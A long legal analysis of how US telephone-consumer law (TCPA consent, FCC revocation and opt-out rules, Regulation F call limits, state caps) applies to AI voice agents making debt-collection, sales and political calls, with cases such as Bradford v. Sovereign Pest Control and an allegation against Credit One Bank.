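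The debtor's consent also covers calls from the collector's AI agent, because the collector is using the agent to make its own calls. The 2008 ruling was about calls made with autodialers and prerecorded messages, and since 2024 the FCC has treated AI voices as artificial voices under the same provision.

But the consent covers only the number the debtor gave the creditor in the original transaction. When that number stops working, collectors often search commercial databases for a new one, a practice called skip tracing. A human may dial the new number, but an AI agent may not unless the debtor has consented in some other way. A deployer that lets its software find and call new numbers is likely to break the law repeatedly without any employee choosing to.

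One objection to the FCC's position is that giving someone a number is at most implied consent, while Congress required express consent. A Florida trial judge accepted this objection in 2013 in *Mais v. Gulf Coast Collection Bureau*. A patient's wife had given his mobile number to a hospital, and a collector working for a radiology practice later left him prerecorded messages. The Eleventh Circuit reversed in 2014, mainly because the Hobbs Act barred the trial judge from questioning an FCC ruling, although the court also found that the ruling covered these facts. *McLaughlin* removed the Hobbs Act ground, so a debtor can now make the 2013 argument in any trial court, and a collector can no longer answer it just by citing the FCC.

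### The courts and the written-consent rule

Courts have weakened the stricter requirement for telemarketing in three decisions. The earliest concerned lead generation, the business of finding possible customers and selling their details. A visitor to an insurance comparison site might tick one box and agree to calls from all of the site's "marketing partners", who can number in the thousands. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC’s TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* recounts how the FCC tried to close this "lead generator loophole" in 2023 by adopting two limits on telemarketing consent. A person could authorise only one seller at a time, and the calls had to be "logically and topically" related to the interaction in which the person consented.

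An insurance marketing group challenged both limits, and three Eleventh Circuit judges struck them down in *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC* on January 24, 2025, days before they were due to take effect. The judges reasoned that the FCC's power to "implement" the statute did not let it alter the statute, and that Congress had required only prior express consent. Because the act does not define consent, they relied on its common-law meaning, as FBT Gibbons' *Catching a Break* explains. Under the FCC's limits, someone on a car-loan site who ticked a separate, clearly labelled box for calls about loan consolidation would still not have consented to those calls.

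The FCC had argued that its limits matched the common understanding of consent. That is plausible for a consumer who ticks a box without seeing the thousands of companies it covers, but much less so for the person with two labelled boxes. Because the limits applied to both, the court was right to reject them as a definition of consent. A consumer can still argue that a particular form was too vague to be a clear agreement. Deployers that buy leads should expect this argument, especially since AI agents make it cheap to call everyone on a purchased list.

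In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026), the Fifth Circuit reviewed the 2012 requirement that consent be written, which the Eleventh Circuit had not reviewed. Radley Bradford gave his mobile number to a pest-control company when he signed a service plan, and later received prerecorded calls asking him to schedule "renewal inspections". He scheduled the inspections and renewed the plan four times before suing. Maatman, Riley and Garippo report in *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* that he sought $1,500 for each of 24 calls, plus damages for a proposed class.

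The trial court had ruled that the calls were not telemarketing, but the appeals judges found that this made no difference because the statute requires the same consent for every kind of prerecorded call. They consulted the 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defined express consent as consent "directly given, either viva voce [by word of mouth] or in writing". Spoken consent was therefore enough, and Bradford had consented by giving his number so that the company could reach him.

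The court's second conclusion is in some tension with the dictionary entry it used for its definition, which requires consent that needs "no inference or implication". The judges inferred that Bradford had agreed to recorded renewal calls because he had given the company his number, which he said was for appointment reminders. They also had evidence that he had confirmed in later conversations that the company could call his mobile, and that he had never objected. Bradford raised the point too late, in his reply brief, so the court gave it little attention. A debtor or customer who raises it from the start may do better in another court.

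A Maryland federal court followed in March 2026 in *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com*, described in Sidley's *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright* (2026). Bradley signed up for a dental savings plan in 2018 and allegedly agreed aloud, but not in writing, to prerecorded calls. When the plan expired, the company called to urge her to renew. The judge had certified a class of former customers and refused to end the case early, but reconsidered after *McLaughlin*, held that spoken consent satisfied the statute and decertified the class. Class actions are harder to bring where spoken consent counts, because the court may have to examine what each customer said. When the law requires written consent, a company that lacks one customer's signature usually lacks everyone's.

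The FCC justified its rule in 2012 by reasoning that the statute does not say what form express consent must take, which left the choice to the agency. Congress also found in 1991 that the FCC should have flexibility to design different rules for different automated calls. *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect real delegations of power, and the plaintiffs in *DentalPlans* argued that the TCPA contains one. The Maryland judge answered that a power to implement the act does not include a power to interpret it. The Fifth Circuit noted that Congress had told the FCC to write rules, but did not consider whether the agency could require writing as proof of consent without changing what consent means. The best remaining argument for the rule is that it could, though one Florida trial court has suggested that Congress may have given the FCC more discretion than the Constitution allows.

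*Bradford* also has a narrower effect than the Eleventh Circuit's ruling. The Eleventh Circuit reviewed the FCC's order directly, so it could vacate the limits nationwide. The Fifth Circuit decided a private lawsuit and left the written-consent rule in place. According to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*, the rule still applies wherever courts have not rejected it. *Bradford* binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it departs from longstanding precedent in other circuits.

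### Written consent under state law and the FTC's rule

*TCPA Reset* (Bond and Ricci, 2026) warns companies calling across state lines that state law can still require written consent where federal law no longer does. Florida's Telephone Solicitation Act requires written consent for unsolicited sales calls that use an automated system to select and dial numbers, or that play a recorded message. An agent that chooses whom to call and then dials fits the first description, even if it composes every sentence during the call. Maryland has generally required written consent for similar calls since its Stop the Spam Calls Act took effect in 2024, so *DentalPlans* may not protect a company whose agent sells to people there.

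*Bradford* also did not change the Telemarketing Sales Rule. Sellers within the FTC's jurisdiction, including those calling in Texas, still need a signed agreement before they deliver a prerecorded sales message. Whether a conversational agent delivers such a message is unsettled, but sellers can avoid the question by collecting written consent.

### Consent that the agent obtains itself

Even if spoken consent is valid, an AI agent cannot obtain it for a call already in progress, because the TCPA requires "prior" consent. An agent that opens with "Is it all right if I talk to you about your account?" has already made a call in an artificial voice, and a "yes" cannot make that call lawful. Some states require telemarketers to ask for permission at the start of a call, within 10 to 30 seconds depending on the state, according to the National Law Review. An agent that complies with such a law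 still needs TCPA consent obtained before it dialled.

The agent can, however, ask for consent to later calls. The simplest time to ask is when the customer calls, because an incoming call needs no consent even if an AI agent answers. A human caller can also ask before handing over to the agent. In the Ninth Circuit, that consent may cover the rest of the same call, because the test under *Howard* is how a call begins.

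For debt collection and other informational calls, a clear spoken "yes" is enough everywhere. For telemarketing, it is enough in the Fifth Circuit and may be enough elsewhere if the company records it. The FCC's 2012 order accepts electronic signatures that comply with the federal E-SIGN Act, including voice recordings and keypresses. The agent would have to read out the required disclosures before the customer answers. A plaintiff could argue that the E-SIGN Act does not let a recording of speech replace disclosures that a law requires in writing. The company can avoid this dispute by getting an ordinary electronic signature through a link sent by text or email, as long as it has permission to send the message.

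The company has to prove consent if the customer later denies it. Bond and Ricci advise companies to document spoken consent carefully and make it independently verifiable. AI callers need particular care because the software that asks for consent often also writes the record of the answer. A note reading "customer agreed to future calls" may rest on an "uh-huh" that the customer meant as "I'm listening". Speech recognition can also drop the "not" from a refusal, and a summary written from that transcript will repeat the mistake.

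An audio recording is much better evidence than the transcript or the summary, because a judge can listen to it. State laws may require the customer's permission to record the call. The deployer should also keep the date, the number, the name the customer gave and the version of the instructions that the agent was following. A language model may phrase the consent question differently on every call, and may sometimes omit that future calls will use an artificial voice. Requiring the agent to ask a fixed question word for word, and then to request a plain yes or no, would give every customer the same disclosure.

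It is less clear whether the consent question must mention AI. Under the 2024 ruling, consent to artificial-voice calls should cover AI voices. In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules for AI-generated calls and asked whether callers should obtain "separate consent" for them, but it appears not to have adopted that requirement. In comments on the proposal, EPIC accepted that ordinary consent was enough for an AI-voiced message that imitates no particular person and does not interact with the listener. A conversational agent does not fit that description. Naming AI in the consent question takes almost no effort and would protect a deployer if the FCC or a court decided that ordinary consent was not enough.

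### Wrong and reassigned numbers

Consent must come from the "called party", who may not be the person the deployer meant to reach. Mobile companies give abandoned numbers to new customers, and people mistype their numbers on forms. In *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery* (2012), a debt-collection case, the Seventh Circuit held that the called party is whoever subscribes to the number at the time of the call. A previous subscriber's consent therefore lapses when the number is reassigned, whether or not the collector knows.

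The FCC set up the Reassigned Numbers Database to help callers avoid calling numbers that have been reassigned to someone else. Phone companies report the numbers they have permanently disconnected, and a caller submits a number with the date on which it last had consent. If the database wrongly shows that the number has not been disconnected since then, the caller is not liable for relying on that result. An automated scheduler can run this check before each call more easily than human callers could. The database does not help with a number that was wrong from the start, because neither the person who answers nor any earlier subscriber gave consent.

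Rachel Grant sued Credit One Bank in a Pennsylvania federal court on November 9, 2026 (Richards, 2026, *Credit One Bank class action alleges company placed illegal robocalls*). She alleges that she has had the same mobile number since at least 2008, has never held a Credit One account and never gave the bank permission to call. Her complaint lists 15 calls for another person between March 29 and October 4, from more than a dozen numbers. Several voicemails allegedly opened with the same greeting from "Taylor, your secured AI assistant calling from Credit One Bank".

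Grant says that on September 23 she called the number in the voicemails and asked a representative to stop the calls, and that two days later she told a second representative that the bank had the wrong number. Twelve of the 15 calls allegedly came between September 23 and October 4. She seeks to represent other people who received such calls without having an account, and a smaller group who kept receiving them after objecting.

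No court has ruled on these allegations. If Grant proves them, the bank will have trouble showing consent, because she has held the number throughout, so no previous subscriber could have given it. At $500 a call, 15 unlawful calls would entitle her to $7,500, or up to three times as much if the bank acted wilfully or knowingly. Plaintiffs often struggle to show that a voice was synthetic, but that should be easier here because the caller, "Taylor", allegedly introduced itself as an AI assistant.

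Credit One had raised a related defence in *N.L. v. Credit One Bank* (2020), a Ninth Circuit case about calls the bank's vendors made to a child whose mobile number had once belonged to a customer. The bank argued that it had intended to reach the customer, who had consented. The court rejected the argument because the customer was no longer the called party.

An AI agent could prevent some of these calls because, unlike a recording, it can understand "you have the wrong number." It could also notice that the name in a voicemail greeting does not match the name on the account. But according to Grant, the warnings went to human representatives, and the calls continued. A deployer needs a single record that both its employees and its scheduler use, so that a correction given to one employee stops every later call to that number.

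### The petition for political calls to mobile phones

Political callers can use artificial voices without consent on landlines, within limits, but not on mobile phones (FCC, *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*). On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth asked the FCC to change this. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes the request as both a waiver of the agency's rule and an exemption from the statute. Either would benefit everyone who makes noncommercial political calls, not only Club for Growth.

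The petition would carry over the conditions for landlines. Each caller could make no more than three calls to a number in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The Dispute Index adds that the petition accepts the statute's condition that the recipient must not pay for the call.

Club for Growth argues that the present rules suppress political speech, and that AI callers could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate by reaching more people. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that political conversations deserve no less constitutional protection than delivery notices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). He was referring to exemptions the FCC has already granted.

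Club for Growth's comparison of political calls to delivery notices is weaker than it sounds, because a delivery notice goes to someone expecting a parcel, while a political call can go to any voter. *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) also makes the constitutional argument risky for callers. Political consultants had objected that Congress let collectors of government-backed debts robocall mobile phones but barred political callers from doing so. The Supreme Court agreed that this was unconstitutional, but it struck down the exemption for debt collectors, as the FCC (2024) noted in its proposal on AI-generated calls, and left the ban on political robocalls in place. A court that accepted Club for Growth's comparison could likewise remove the exemption for delivery notices.

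Opponents focus on the number of callers. Writing for NCLC, Rouzer (2026) notes in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that the limit would apply to each caller separately, so ten campaigns and committees could together make thirty calls a month to the same voter. Callers would also have ten days to act on an opt-out, so a voter who opted out in the last week of a campaign could still get calls until the election. Rouzer adds that AI agents may state falsehoods or tell voters what they want to hear. EPIC argues that "political calls" has no workable definition, and Commissioner Anna Gomez predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

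Some election and fraud laws would still apply to deceptive calls, as Club for Growth's supporters can point out and the Associated Press report confirms. But those laws punish a false message only after voters have heard it, and they do not restrict truthful calls that people do not want. Only the petition's limits would restrict the volume of those calls, and because they apply to each caller separately, they would not control the total in a contested election.

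The FCC took comments until October 19 and could have ruled before the November 3 midterm elections. It appears not to have, and a political group that wants an AI agent to call mobile phones still needs each voter's consent.

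## Refusals and opt-outs heard by a machine

Someone who wants an AI agent to stop calling will usually tell it to stop. The deployer's legal duties then depend on the kind of call and on how the law interprets those words. US federal law gives people five ways to refuse calls, but they can use only some of them by speaking to the caller.

A person can put their number on the National Do Not Call Registry, which bars sales calls from every seller except those with the person's written permission or a recent business relationship. They can also ask a company to add them to its own do-not-call list, which stops its sales calls even to existing customers. Both lists apply to human callers and AI agents.

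A person can also revoke consent, which stops only the calls that require consent. A bank whose customer revokes consent to AI payment reminders can still have an employee dial the number by hand.

The other two ways apply only to debt collectors. Under the FDCPA, a collector that receives a written demand to cease communication must stop contacting the debtor about that debt, apart from a few notices, such as one confirming that it is stopping. The trade association ACA International notes that the CFPB refused to extend this right to spoken demands because the statute requires writing. An email or text can count as writing if the collector accepts messages that way. A call transcript probably does not count, because the collector's software wrote it.

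ACA International warns collectors that a spoken "stop calling" may be a request not to use a particular medium. Regulation F (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) bars a collector from using a medium that the person has asked it not to use. The ban applies to the collection of "any debt", so one request covers every account the collector holds for that person.

| Refusal | How a person makes it | What it stops | Time to comply |
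|---|---|---|---|
| National Do Not Call Registry | Registers the number with the FTC | Sales calls from most sellers | Sellers must update their copy at least every 31 days |
| Company do-not-call list | Tells the caller or uses its automated opt-out | That company's sales calls for five years, and its artificial-voice calls to landlines that are exempt from consent | A reasonable time, at most ten business days |
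| Revocation of consent | Uses the caller's designated method or, if there is none, any reasonable means | That caller's artificial-voice and autodialled calls, sometimes in one category only | A reasonable time, at most ten business days |
| Written demand to cease communication | Writes to the debt collector | Nearly all contact by that collector about the debt | On receipt |
| Request not to use a medium | Tells the debt collector, aloud or in writing | That collector's use of the medium, or of one telephone number | No grace period |

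### The FCC's revocation rule

The TCPA does not mention withdrawing consent. In 2015 the FCC ruled that people may withdraw it in any reasonable manner that clearly expresses the wish, and that callers may not insist on their own procedure. The FCC (2024) wrote this into its rules, set the limit of ten business days for honoring requests, and listed some methods that always count as reasonable, such as texting "stop". If a person used another method, such as a voicemail, and produced evidence of the request, consent was presumed to have ended unless the caller could show otherwise.

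The 2024 rule also had a "revoke-all" provision, under which refusing one kind of robocall would end consent to every other kind from the same caller. A customer who stopped a utility's payment reminders would also have stopped its outage notices. Companies objected that separate business units would have to share every refusal. The provision was due to take effect on April 11, 2025, but the FCC postponed it for a year and then, in January 2026, postponed it again until January 31, 2027.

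In October 2025 the FCC proposed changing its revoke-all provision. In *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025), it asked how to give people more control over which calls a refusal stops, and whether callers should be able to designate an exclusive method for revoking consent. According to the National Law Review, the FCC had asked in an earlier draft about eliminating the provision entirely.

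In June 2026 the American Bankers Association, the debt collectors' group ACA International and the consumer lawyers at NCLC jointly proposed a compromise to the FCC. Dodd Frank Update reports that it would let a caller apply a refusal to only one category of message if the caller told people how it would interpret the refusal and gave them a way to stop all messages. The rule the FCC drafted in September would let callers limit refusals without meeting either condition, but the agency is now asking whether to require a way to stop all messages.

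The new rule replaced the revoke-all provision on November 25, 2026, before that provision had taken effect. A caller can limit a refusal to one category of calls only if the calls are informational. A refusal made in response to a sales call ends consent to all of that caller's telemarketing robocalls. According to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, a caller may designate one or more of three methods as the exclusive means of refusal: an automated voice or key-press opt-out during the call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or telephone number for refusals. The caller must disclose its choice in the call or text. A caller that designates none must honour any reasonable refusal.

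The FCC allowed exclusive opt-out methods largely because companies complained about the cost of recognising unusual refusals, which employees often had to process by hand. One commenter accused litigants of deliberately choosing ambiguous phrases that automated systems would miss. These arguments are weak when a deployer's agent can understand "lose my number", but the rule makes no exception for such deployers.

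A customer who sues over an ignored refusal can argue that the right to withdraw consent does not come only from the FCC. In *Osorio v. State Farm Bank* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit held that people could revoke consent orally "in the absence of any contractual restriction to the contrary". A deployer would point to that exception and to *Reyes v. Lincoln Automotive Financial Services* (2017), in which the Second Circuit held that a customer could not unilaterally withdraw consent given as a term of a contract. The customer's case is therefore stronger if the restriction appears only in the agent's script, not in a signed contract.

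Debt collectors gain less from the change. ACA International asked the FCC to let collectors designate the written notice required by debt-collection law as their exclusive opt-out method, and the FCC refused. A collector can designate a website, but a debtor who says "stop calling me" has probably still made a request under Regulation F that the collector stop using phone calls. A creditor collecting its own debt generally has no duty under Regulation F to honor that request.

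### The automated opt-out

Artificial-voice sales calls must let people opt out during the call. The FTC introduced this requirement for prerecorded sales calls in December 2008, and the FCC's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2012) added a similar one to the TCPA rules. Under 47 CFR 64.1200(b)(3), a caller must provide "an automated, interactive voice- and/or key press-activated opt-out mechanism", with brief instructions, within two seconds of identifying itself. When someone uses the mechanism, it must automatically add their number to the caller's do-not-call list and immediately end the call. A voicemail must include a toll-free number that connects to the same mechanism.

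The requirement also covers some non-sales calls, including artificial-voice calls that a debt collector makes to a landline without consent. The 2026 changes left the requirement in place, so a seller using an AI agent cannot offer a website instead.

When the agencies wrote these rules, a typical opt-out mechanism was a recording that asked people to press a number or say a particular word. An AI agent can recognise a refusal in almost any wording. The text of the rule seems to allow this, because the agent is automated, interactive and responds to the voice, and nothing requires a fixed vocabulary. The FDIC's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act*, a chapter of the bank regulator's examination manual, describes the purpose as letting people "immediately tell the telemarketer to stop calling". An agent that understands serves that purpose better than a recording that waits for a key press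 when someone ignores the instructions and just says "take me off your list".

Besides understanding refusals, the agent must announce the opt-out at the start of the call, which a deployer may be tempted to omit if it wants the agent to sound like a human salesperson. The agent must also hang up as soon as the person refuses. An agent instructed to overcome objections may instead reply "I understand, but can I ask why?", which breaks the rule even if it adds the number to the do-not-call list afterwards.

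The word "automatically" is also hard to apply to spoken opt-outs. A key press sends a tone that ordinary software can link directly to the do-not-call list. When a person speaks, a language model may first have to decide whether the words are a refusal and then call the function that records it. A plaintiff could argue that a mechanism is not automatic if it works only when the model decides correctly. The deployer could reply that older voice menus also had to interpret speech and sometimes failed. Neither the FCC nor any court appears to have settled the question.

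A deployer can avoid most of this dispute by having the agent begin with a fixed announcement, such as "Press 9 or say 'stop calling' at any time to come off our list". Separate software can then detect the tone or phrase, record the number and end the call without waiting for the language model. The model would still handle refusals phrased differently, but the required opt-out would not depend on it.

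### From a spoken refusal to the next call

Suppose a collection agency's AI agent calls a man about an overdue card bill. He says, "Stop calling me, I'm at work," and hangs up. The agency has his consent to artificial-voice calls and has not designated an exclusive way to revoke it. Whether he gets another call depends on how the software handles his words.

A voice agent may miss "stop calling me" if a consumer talks over it, and may discard the consumer's last words if it stops processing when the line goes dead. The transcript might then contain only "I'm at work". Testing is needed to determine how often such mistakes happen, but a request counts legally even if the software missed it. Under the FCC's rule, the consumer has to produce evidence of the request, which could be their own testimony, and the collection agency must then show that the consumer did not refuse in a reasonable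 way. An agency that kept only the faulty transcript would have little evidence to rebut the consumer's account. A complete recording would show what was said, although it might prove the consumer's case.

**Interpretation.** Even with an accurate transcript, the model may treat the sentence as a request to call later and schedule another attempt for the evening. He may have meant only that the agency should not call him at work, but he told it to stop calling, and obeying those words is safer. If he had stayed on the line, the agent could have asked which he meant. The FCC's rule allows a text confirming a revocation, and presumes that the person's consent covers the text if the caller sends it within five minutes, but a confirmation call has no such protection. The joint letter asked the FCC to allow one.

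A person who says "I'm at work" may be telling a debt collector that the time or place is inconvenient, which a separate rule covers, but the statement alone is not a refusal of future calls. On a sales call, "I'm not interested" is ambiguous because it may refer only to the product. A court might not count it as a do-not-call request, but a seller loses little by treating it as one.

Some statements matter even when they don't add the person to a do-not-call list. Regulation F presumes that a collector complies with its limit on repeated calls if the collector stays within set numbers. The CFPB's *Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, the rule's text with official commentary, lists statements that can help rebut this presumption, such as a person saying that they don't owe the debt or refuse to pay it. An agent that records each call only as "no payment" or "call back" loses this information,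 and its scheduler may keep calling up to the numerical limit.

A debtor may say "You have the wrong person" as an excuse, and a human collector might reasonably doubt it. If it is true, however, the deployer probably never had the consent of the person who answered, and each further artificial-voice call to that person's mobile phone is a violation. The ten business days allowed for processing a withdrawal of consent do not help, because this person had no consent to withdraw. The safest response is to suspend calls to the number until someone has checked whose it is. The CFPB's commentary makes this easier for a collector, because calls to a number that turns out to be someone else's do not count towards the call limit for the real debtor.

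The agent must then save the refusal where the call scheduler will find it, in a record that fits the type of refusal. A sales opt-out applies to the telephone number. A request that a debt collector stop using a particular medium, such as phone calls, applies to the person, across all of that person's debts with the collector. A written demand to cease communication applies to the debt. If a consumer asks a collector to stop calling and the software marks only his card account "do not call", it may still call him about a medical bill that the same agency is collecting.

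Under 47 CFR 64.1200(d), a company that makes telemarketing calls must record a do-not-call request when the person makes it. If another business, such as the seller's calling platform, keeps the list, the company on whose behalf the call is made is liable for any failure to honour the request. The same rule requires companies to train "personnel" in the use of the do-not-call list, which assumes that employees take the requests. A deployer can train the people who write the agent's instructions, but the nearest equivalent for the agent itself is a test of whether it records refusals correctly, and the rule does not require one.

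**Other campaigns and agents.** When someone refuses further calls, their number may already be in tomorrow's call queue, on a list sent to a second vendor, or with another agent that is dialling at that moment. The FCC requires callers to act on a refusal within a "reasonable time", up to a maximum of ten business days. Under the FCC's rule (eCFR, *Delivery restrictions*), banks sending exempt fraud alerts must honour an opt-out immediately, and parcel companies have six business days. If an agent can update a shared list within seconds, its deployer will find it hard to justify a call the following afternoon. The FCC is considering a general limit of seven business days.

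The time limit is stricter for a debt collector because Regulation F sets no grace period for honoring a person's request to stop using a particular medium, such as phone calls. The agency in this example would risk a violation by calling the man again the next day, even if the FCC's rule allowed it more time.

In the lawsuit against Credit One Bank, Rachel Grant says she received twelve calls from the day she first asked the bank to stop. All of them fell within ten business days of that request. If she had been a customer who had consented, the bank could have argued that it still had time to comply. She says she was never a customer, and if that is true, the ten-day deadline does not protect the bank.

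Under the FCC's rules, a do-not-call request applies to the company on whose behalf the call was made. It extends to that company's affiliates only if the person would reasonably expect them to be included, given how the caller identified itself and what it was selling. A deployer using one agent under several brand names may therefore need to treat refusals differently depending on the name the agent gave. The FCC is asking whether separately branded divisions should count as separate callers. If it decides they should, the same agent could lawfully call someone under one name after that person had refused its calls under another.

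## How often an agent may call

People who never answer the phone have no chance to tell an agent to stop, so their main protection is a limit on the number of calls. US federal law sets two limits that matter for most AI callers. Regulation F limits how often debt collectors, human or machine, may call, and an FCC rule limits artificial-voice calls to landlines without consent. Federal law sets no numerical limit on many other business calls.

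### Regulation F's seven-call presumption

The FDCPA bars collectors from calling "repeatedly or continuously" in order to annoy, abuse or harass someone, but it does not set a number of calls. Under Regulation F, a collector is presumed to comply if it places no more than seven calls in seven consecutive days to a particular person about a particular debt, and waits seven days after a telephone conversation about the debt before calling again. A collector that breaks either condition is presumed to have violated the rule.

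The seven days are a moving window, not a calendar week. In an example from the CFPB's commentary, a collector places its first call on Wednesday, April 1, and six more by Tuesday, April 7. It can call again on April 8, when the first call is no longer within the seven-day window. The seven-day wait after a conversation includes the day of the conversation, so a collector that speaks to someone on a Friday can call again the following Friday.

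*CFPB Releases Reg F Guidance*, an article in the collectors' trade publication insideARM, reports the CFPB's view that Regulation F has no fixed cap on calls, although collectors often say it does. The CFPB proposed a fixed limit in 2019 but replaced it in the final rule with presumptions that either side can rebut with evidence.

A debtor can show harassment even if the collector made seven calls or fewer. Relevant evidence includes two unanswered calls within five minutes, or all seven calls on one day. A collector can defend an extra call if, for instance, the line dropped during settlement negotiations and it called back immediately, or if it called to warn that the creditor was about to charge a late fee. It cannot defend an extra call by citing a "one-time only" discount that it could have offered again the next week, because it created that deadline itself.

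Software can easily detect a dropped call, but judging whether a deadline is genuine is harder because that depends on the creditor's terms and on what the collector is free to offer. If a deployer's scheduler calls again whenever a discount is about to expire, the deployer will exceed the limit without a defence. How a court decides whether software "intended" to harass anyone is a separate problem.

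When the CFPB wrote the rule, it had evidence on call volumes from its survey of consumers, published in 2017. More than a third of the people whom a creditor or collector had contacted about a debt said the company usually tried to reach them at least four times a week. About one in six said it tried eight or more times a week, and nearly two-thirds said it contacted them too often. The figures are based on consumers' recollections rather than dialling records, and they cover creditors as well as collectors. They suggest that most companies already called no more than seven times a week, but a substantial minority called more often.

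### What counts as a call

A call counts toward the limit if it connects to the dialled number, even if it rings unanswered or goes to voicemail and the caller leaves no message. A busy signal or an out-of-service number does not count. An agent that hangs up whenever it detects a voicemail greeting therefore uses up its allowance as quickly as one that leaves messages.

Calls that the debtor has invited do not count either. If someone tells a collector to "call back on Monday", the collector can do so without waiting seven days. The permission lasts for up to seven days and ends early if the person withdraws it or has another conversation about the debt. In one of the CFPB's examples, a consumer emails a collector saying it can call to discuss repayment, and none of the eight unanswered calls that the collector then places in three days counts towards the limit.

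This exception could become much more important with AI callers. Human collectors can ask for permission to call again, but a deployer can instruct its agent to end every conversation by asking, "Is it all right if I call you again on Thursday?" A debtor who says "fine" to get off the phone has given up the seven-day wait.

A debtor's own call to the collector doesn't count towards the seven-call limit, as insideARM notes, but it does start the seven-day wait if the two discuss the debt. A collector that uses separate agents for incoming and outgoing calls must therefore connect their records. Otherwise, the outgoing agent may call a debtor the day after he phoned to dispute his balance.

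Texts and emails do not count towards the numerical limit, but they still fall under Regulation F's general ban on harassment. The CFPB gives two examples of collectors who would likely violate that ban. One sends numerous unsolicited texts every day for several days, and the other places only seven calls in a week but also sends multiple emails. The CFPB doesn't say how many messages are too many, so a collector that programs an agent to switch to texts after the seventh call has no set number at which to stop it.

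### The FCC's limit and state caps

Under FCC rules, a business may make up to three artificial-voice calls to a residential landline in any 30 consecutive days without consent, as long as it isn't selling anything and honours opt-outs. The same limit applies to nonprofits and to callers with no commercial purpose, such as political campaigns. Health-care providers covered by federal privacy law may make one call a day, up to three a week.

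Exempt calls to landlines had no numerical limit until Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, which told the FCC to set one. The FCC (2021) limited noncommercial calls to three a month, reasoning that this would give callers several opportunities to deliver their message. The limit applies to each line, regardless of how many debts or subjects the calls concern, and its wording covers both answered and unanswered calls. It no longer applies once the person consents.

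Some calls that are allowed to mobile phones without consent are also limited in number. A bank may send up to three messages about a suspected fraud over three days, and a health-care provider may send at most one message a day and three a week. Neither exemption covers debt collection, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, so a hospital cannot use its allowance for appointment reminders to collect an unpaid bill.

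Federal law sets no numerical limit on sales calls once the seller has the necessary consent, though the Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids calling someone repeatedly with intent to annoy them. Florida's Telephone Solicitation Act allows a seller no more than three sales calls to a person in 24 hours about the same subject, and the seller cannot avoid the limit by calling from different numbers. Oklahoma and Maryland have adopted similar limits. All three limits are daily, so a seller could still call someone 21 times in a week.

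Massachusetts is much stricter about debts. Its attorney general's regulations allow two telephone communications in seven days to a debtor's home or mobile number, and they bind creditors as well as collection agencies. *Armata v. Target* (2018) concerned calls that Target made with an automatic dialler about a store debit card debt. The state's highest court rejected Target's argument that a call had to reach the customer to count, and held that the limit covered unanswered calls when the company could have left a voicemail and chose not to. The ruling leaves a creditor little room to argue that its agent's unanswered calls do not count toward the limit.

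### One borrower with three debts

Suppose one collection agency handles a woman's hospital bill and two credit card balances, and she never answers the phone. Regulation F applies its limit to each debt, so the agency can call seven times a week about each one. Under the CFPB's commentary on the same case, the agency would still be presumed to comply after 21 unanswered calls in seven days. That is three calls a day, or 90 in 30 days.

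If nobody answers a call, no debt has been discussed, so the agency may count the call toward any one of the debts, even if the caller meant to raise two. A scheduler can therefore use the whole allowance by spreading its unanswered calls evenly across the accounts. If the three debts were student loans under one account number, Regulation F would treat them as a single debt and the allowance would fall to seven calls.

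The TCPA limits how much of this allowance an AI agent can use. Without the woman's consent, the agent may not call her mobile phone at all, and it may call her landline only three times in 30 days. If she gave her mobile number to the hospital but not to the card companies, her consent probably covers only calls about the hospital bill. The agent could then call her mobile seven times a week, but only about that bill. With consent for all three debts, it could make all 21 weekly calls.

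The limit changes when she answers. If the agent discusses only the hospital bill, the agency must wait seven days before calling about that bill again, but it can still make 14 calls a week about the cards. If the agent discusses all three debts, the agency must stop calling about any of them for seven days. A deployer can therefore make more calls by telling its agent to discuss only one debt per conversation.

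If the agent calls about a hospital bill and the consumer wants to talk about a credit card debt instead, the seven-day wait begins for both debts. The call record must show both so that the scheduler can apply both waits. If the software logs the conversation only under the hospital bill, a call about the card during the wait will put the agency in presumed violation.

If she owes all three debts to one bank, and the bank calls her itself under its own name, the rules are different. NAFCU explains that the FDCPA generally does not cover creditors collecting their own debts, so the limit of 21 calls and the seven-day wait do not apply. The TCPA still restricts artificial voices, but the bank will usually have her consent because she gave it her number when she applied for the accounts. Its agent may then call her mobile ten times a day without exceeding any numerical federal limit.

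The table shows the federal numbers for unanswered calls in this example, assuming that employees do not use an autodialler. Regulation F counts calls per person, so the 21 covers all her telephone numbers together.

| Caller | Mobile, no consent | Mobile, consent for all three debts | Landline, no consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collector's employee | 21 a week | 21 a week | 21 a week |
| Debt collector's AI agent | None | 21 a week | 3 in 30 days |
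| Creditor's employee | No numerical limit | No numerical limit | No numerical limit |
| Creditor's AI agent | None | No numerical limit | 3 in 30 days |

The woman still has some protection from the bank. She can withdraw her consent, and federal law prohibits banks from treating customers unfairly or abusively, though it doesn't specify how many calls are too many. If she lives in Massachusetts, the limit of two calls a week applies. New York City's new rule may also limit the bank to three attempts a week per account.

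Rachel Grant alleges that Credit One Bank called her 12 times in 12 days. A collection agency calling about a single debt at that rate could have stayed within Regulation F's limit of seven calls in seven days, as long as nobody discussed the debt with the agency. The limit did not apply to Credit One if it was calling as a creditor in its own name.

### Does the cost of labour keep calls down?

These generous limits would matter less if callers never came near them. A human collector costs money for every minute on the phone, so one might expect companies to make far fewer than 21 calls a week. If that expense has kept calls down, AI agents will remove the restraint.

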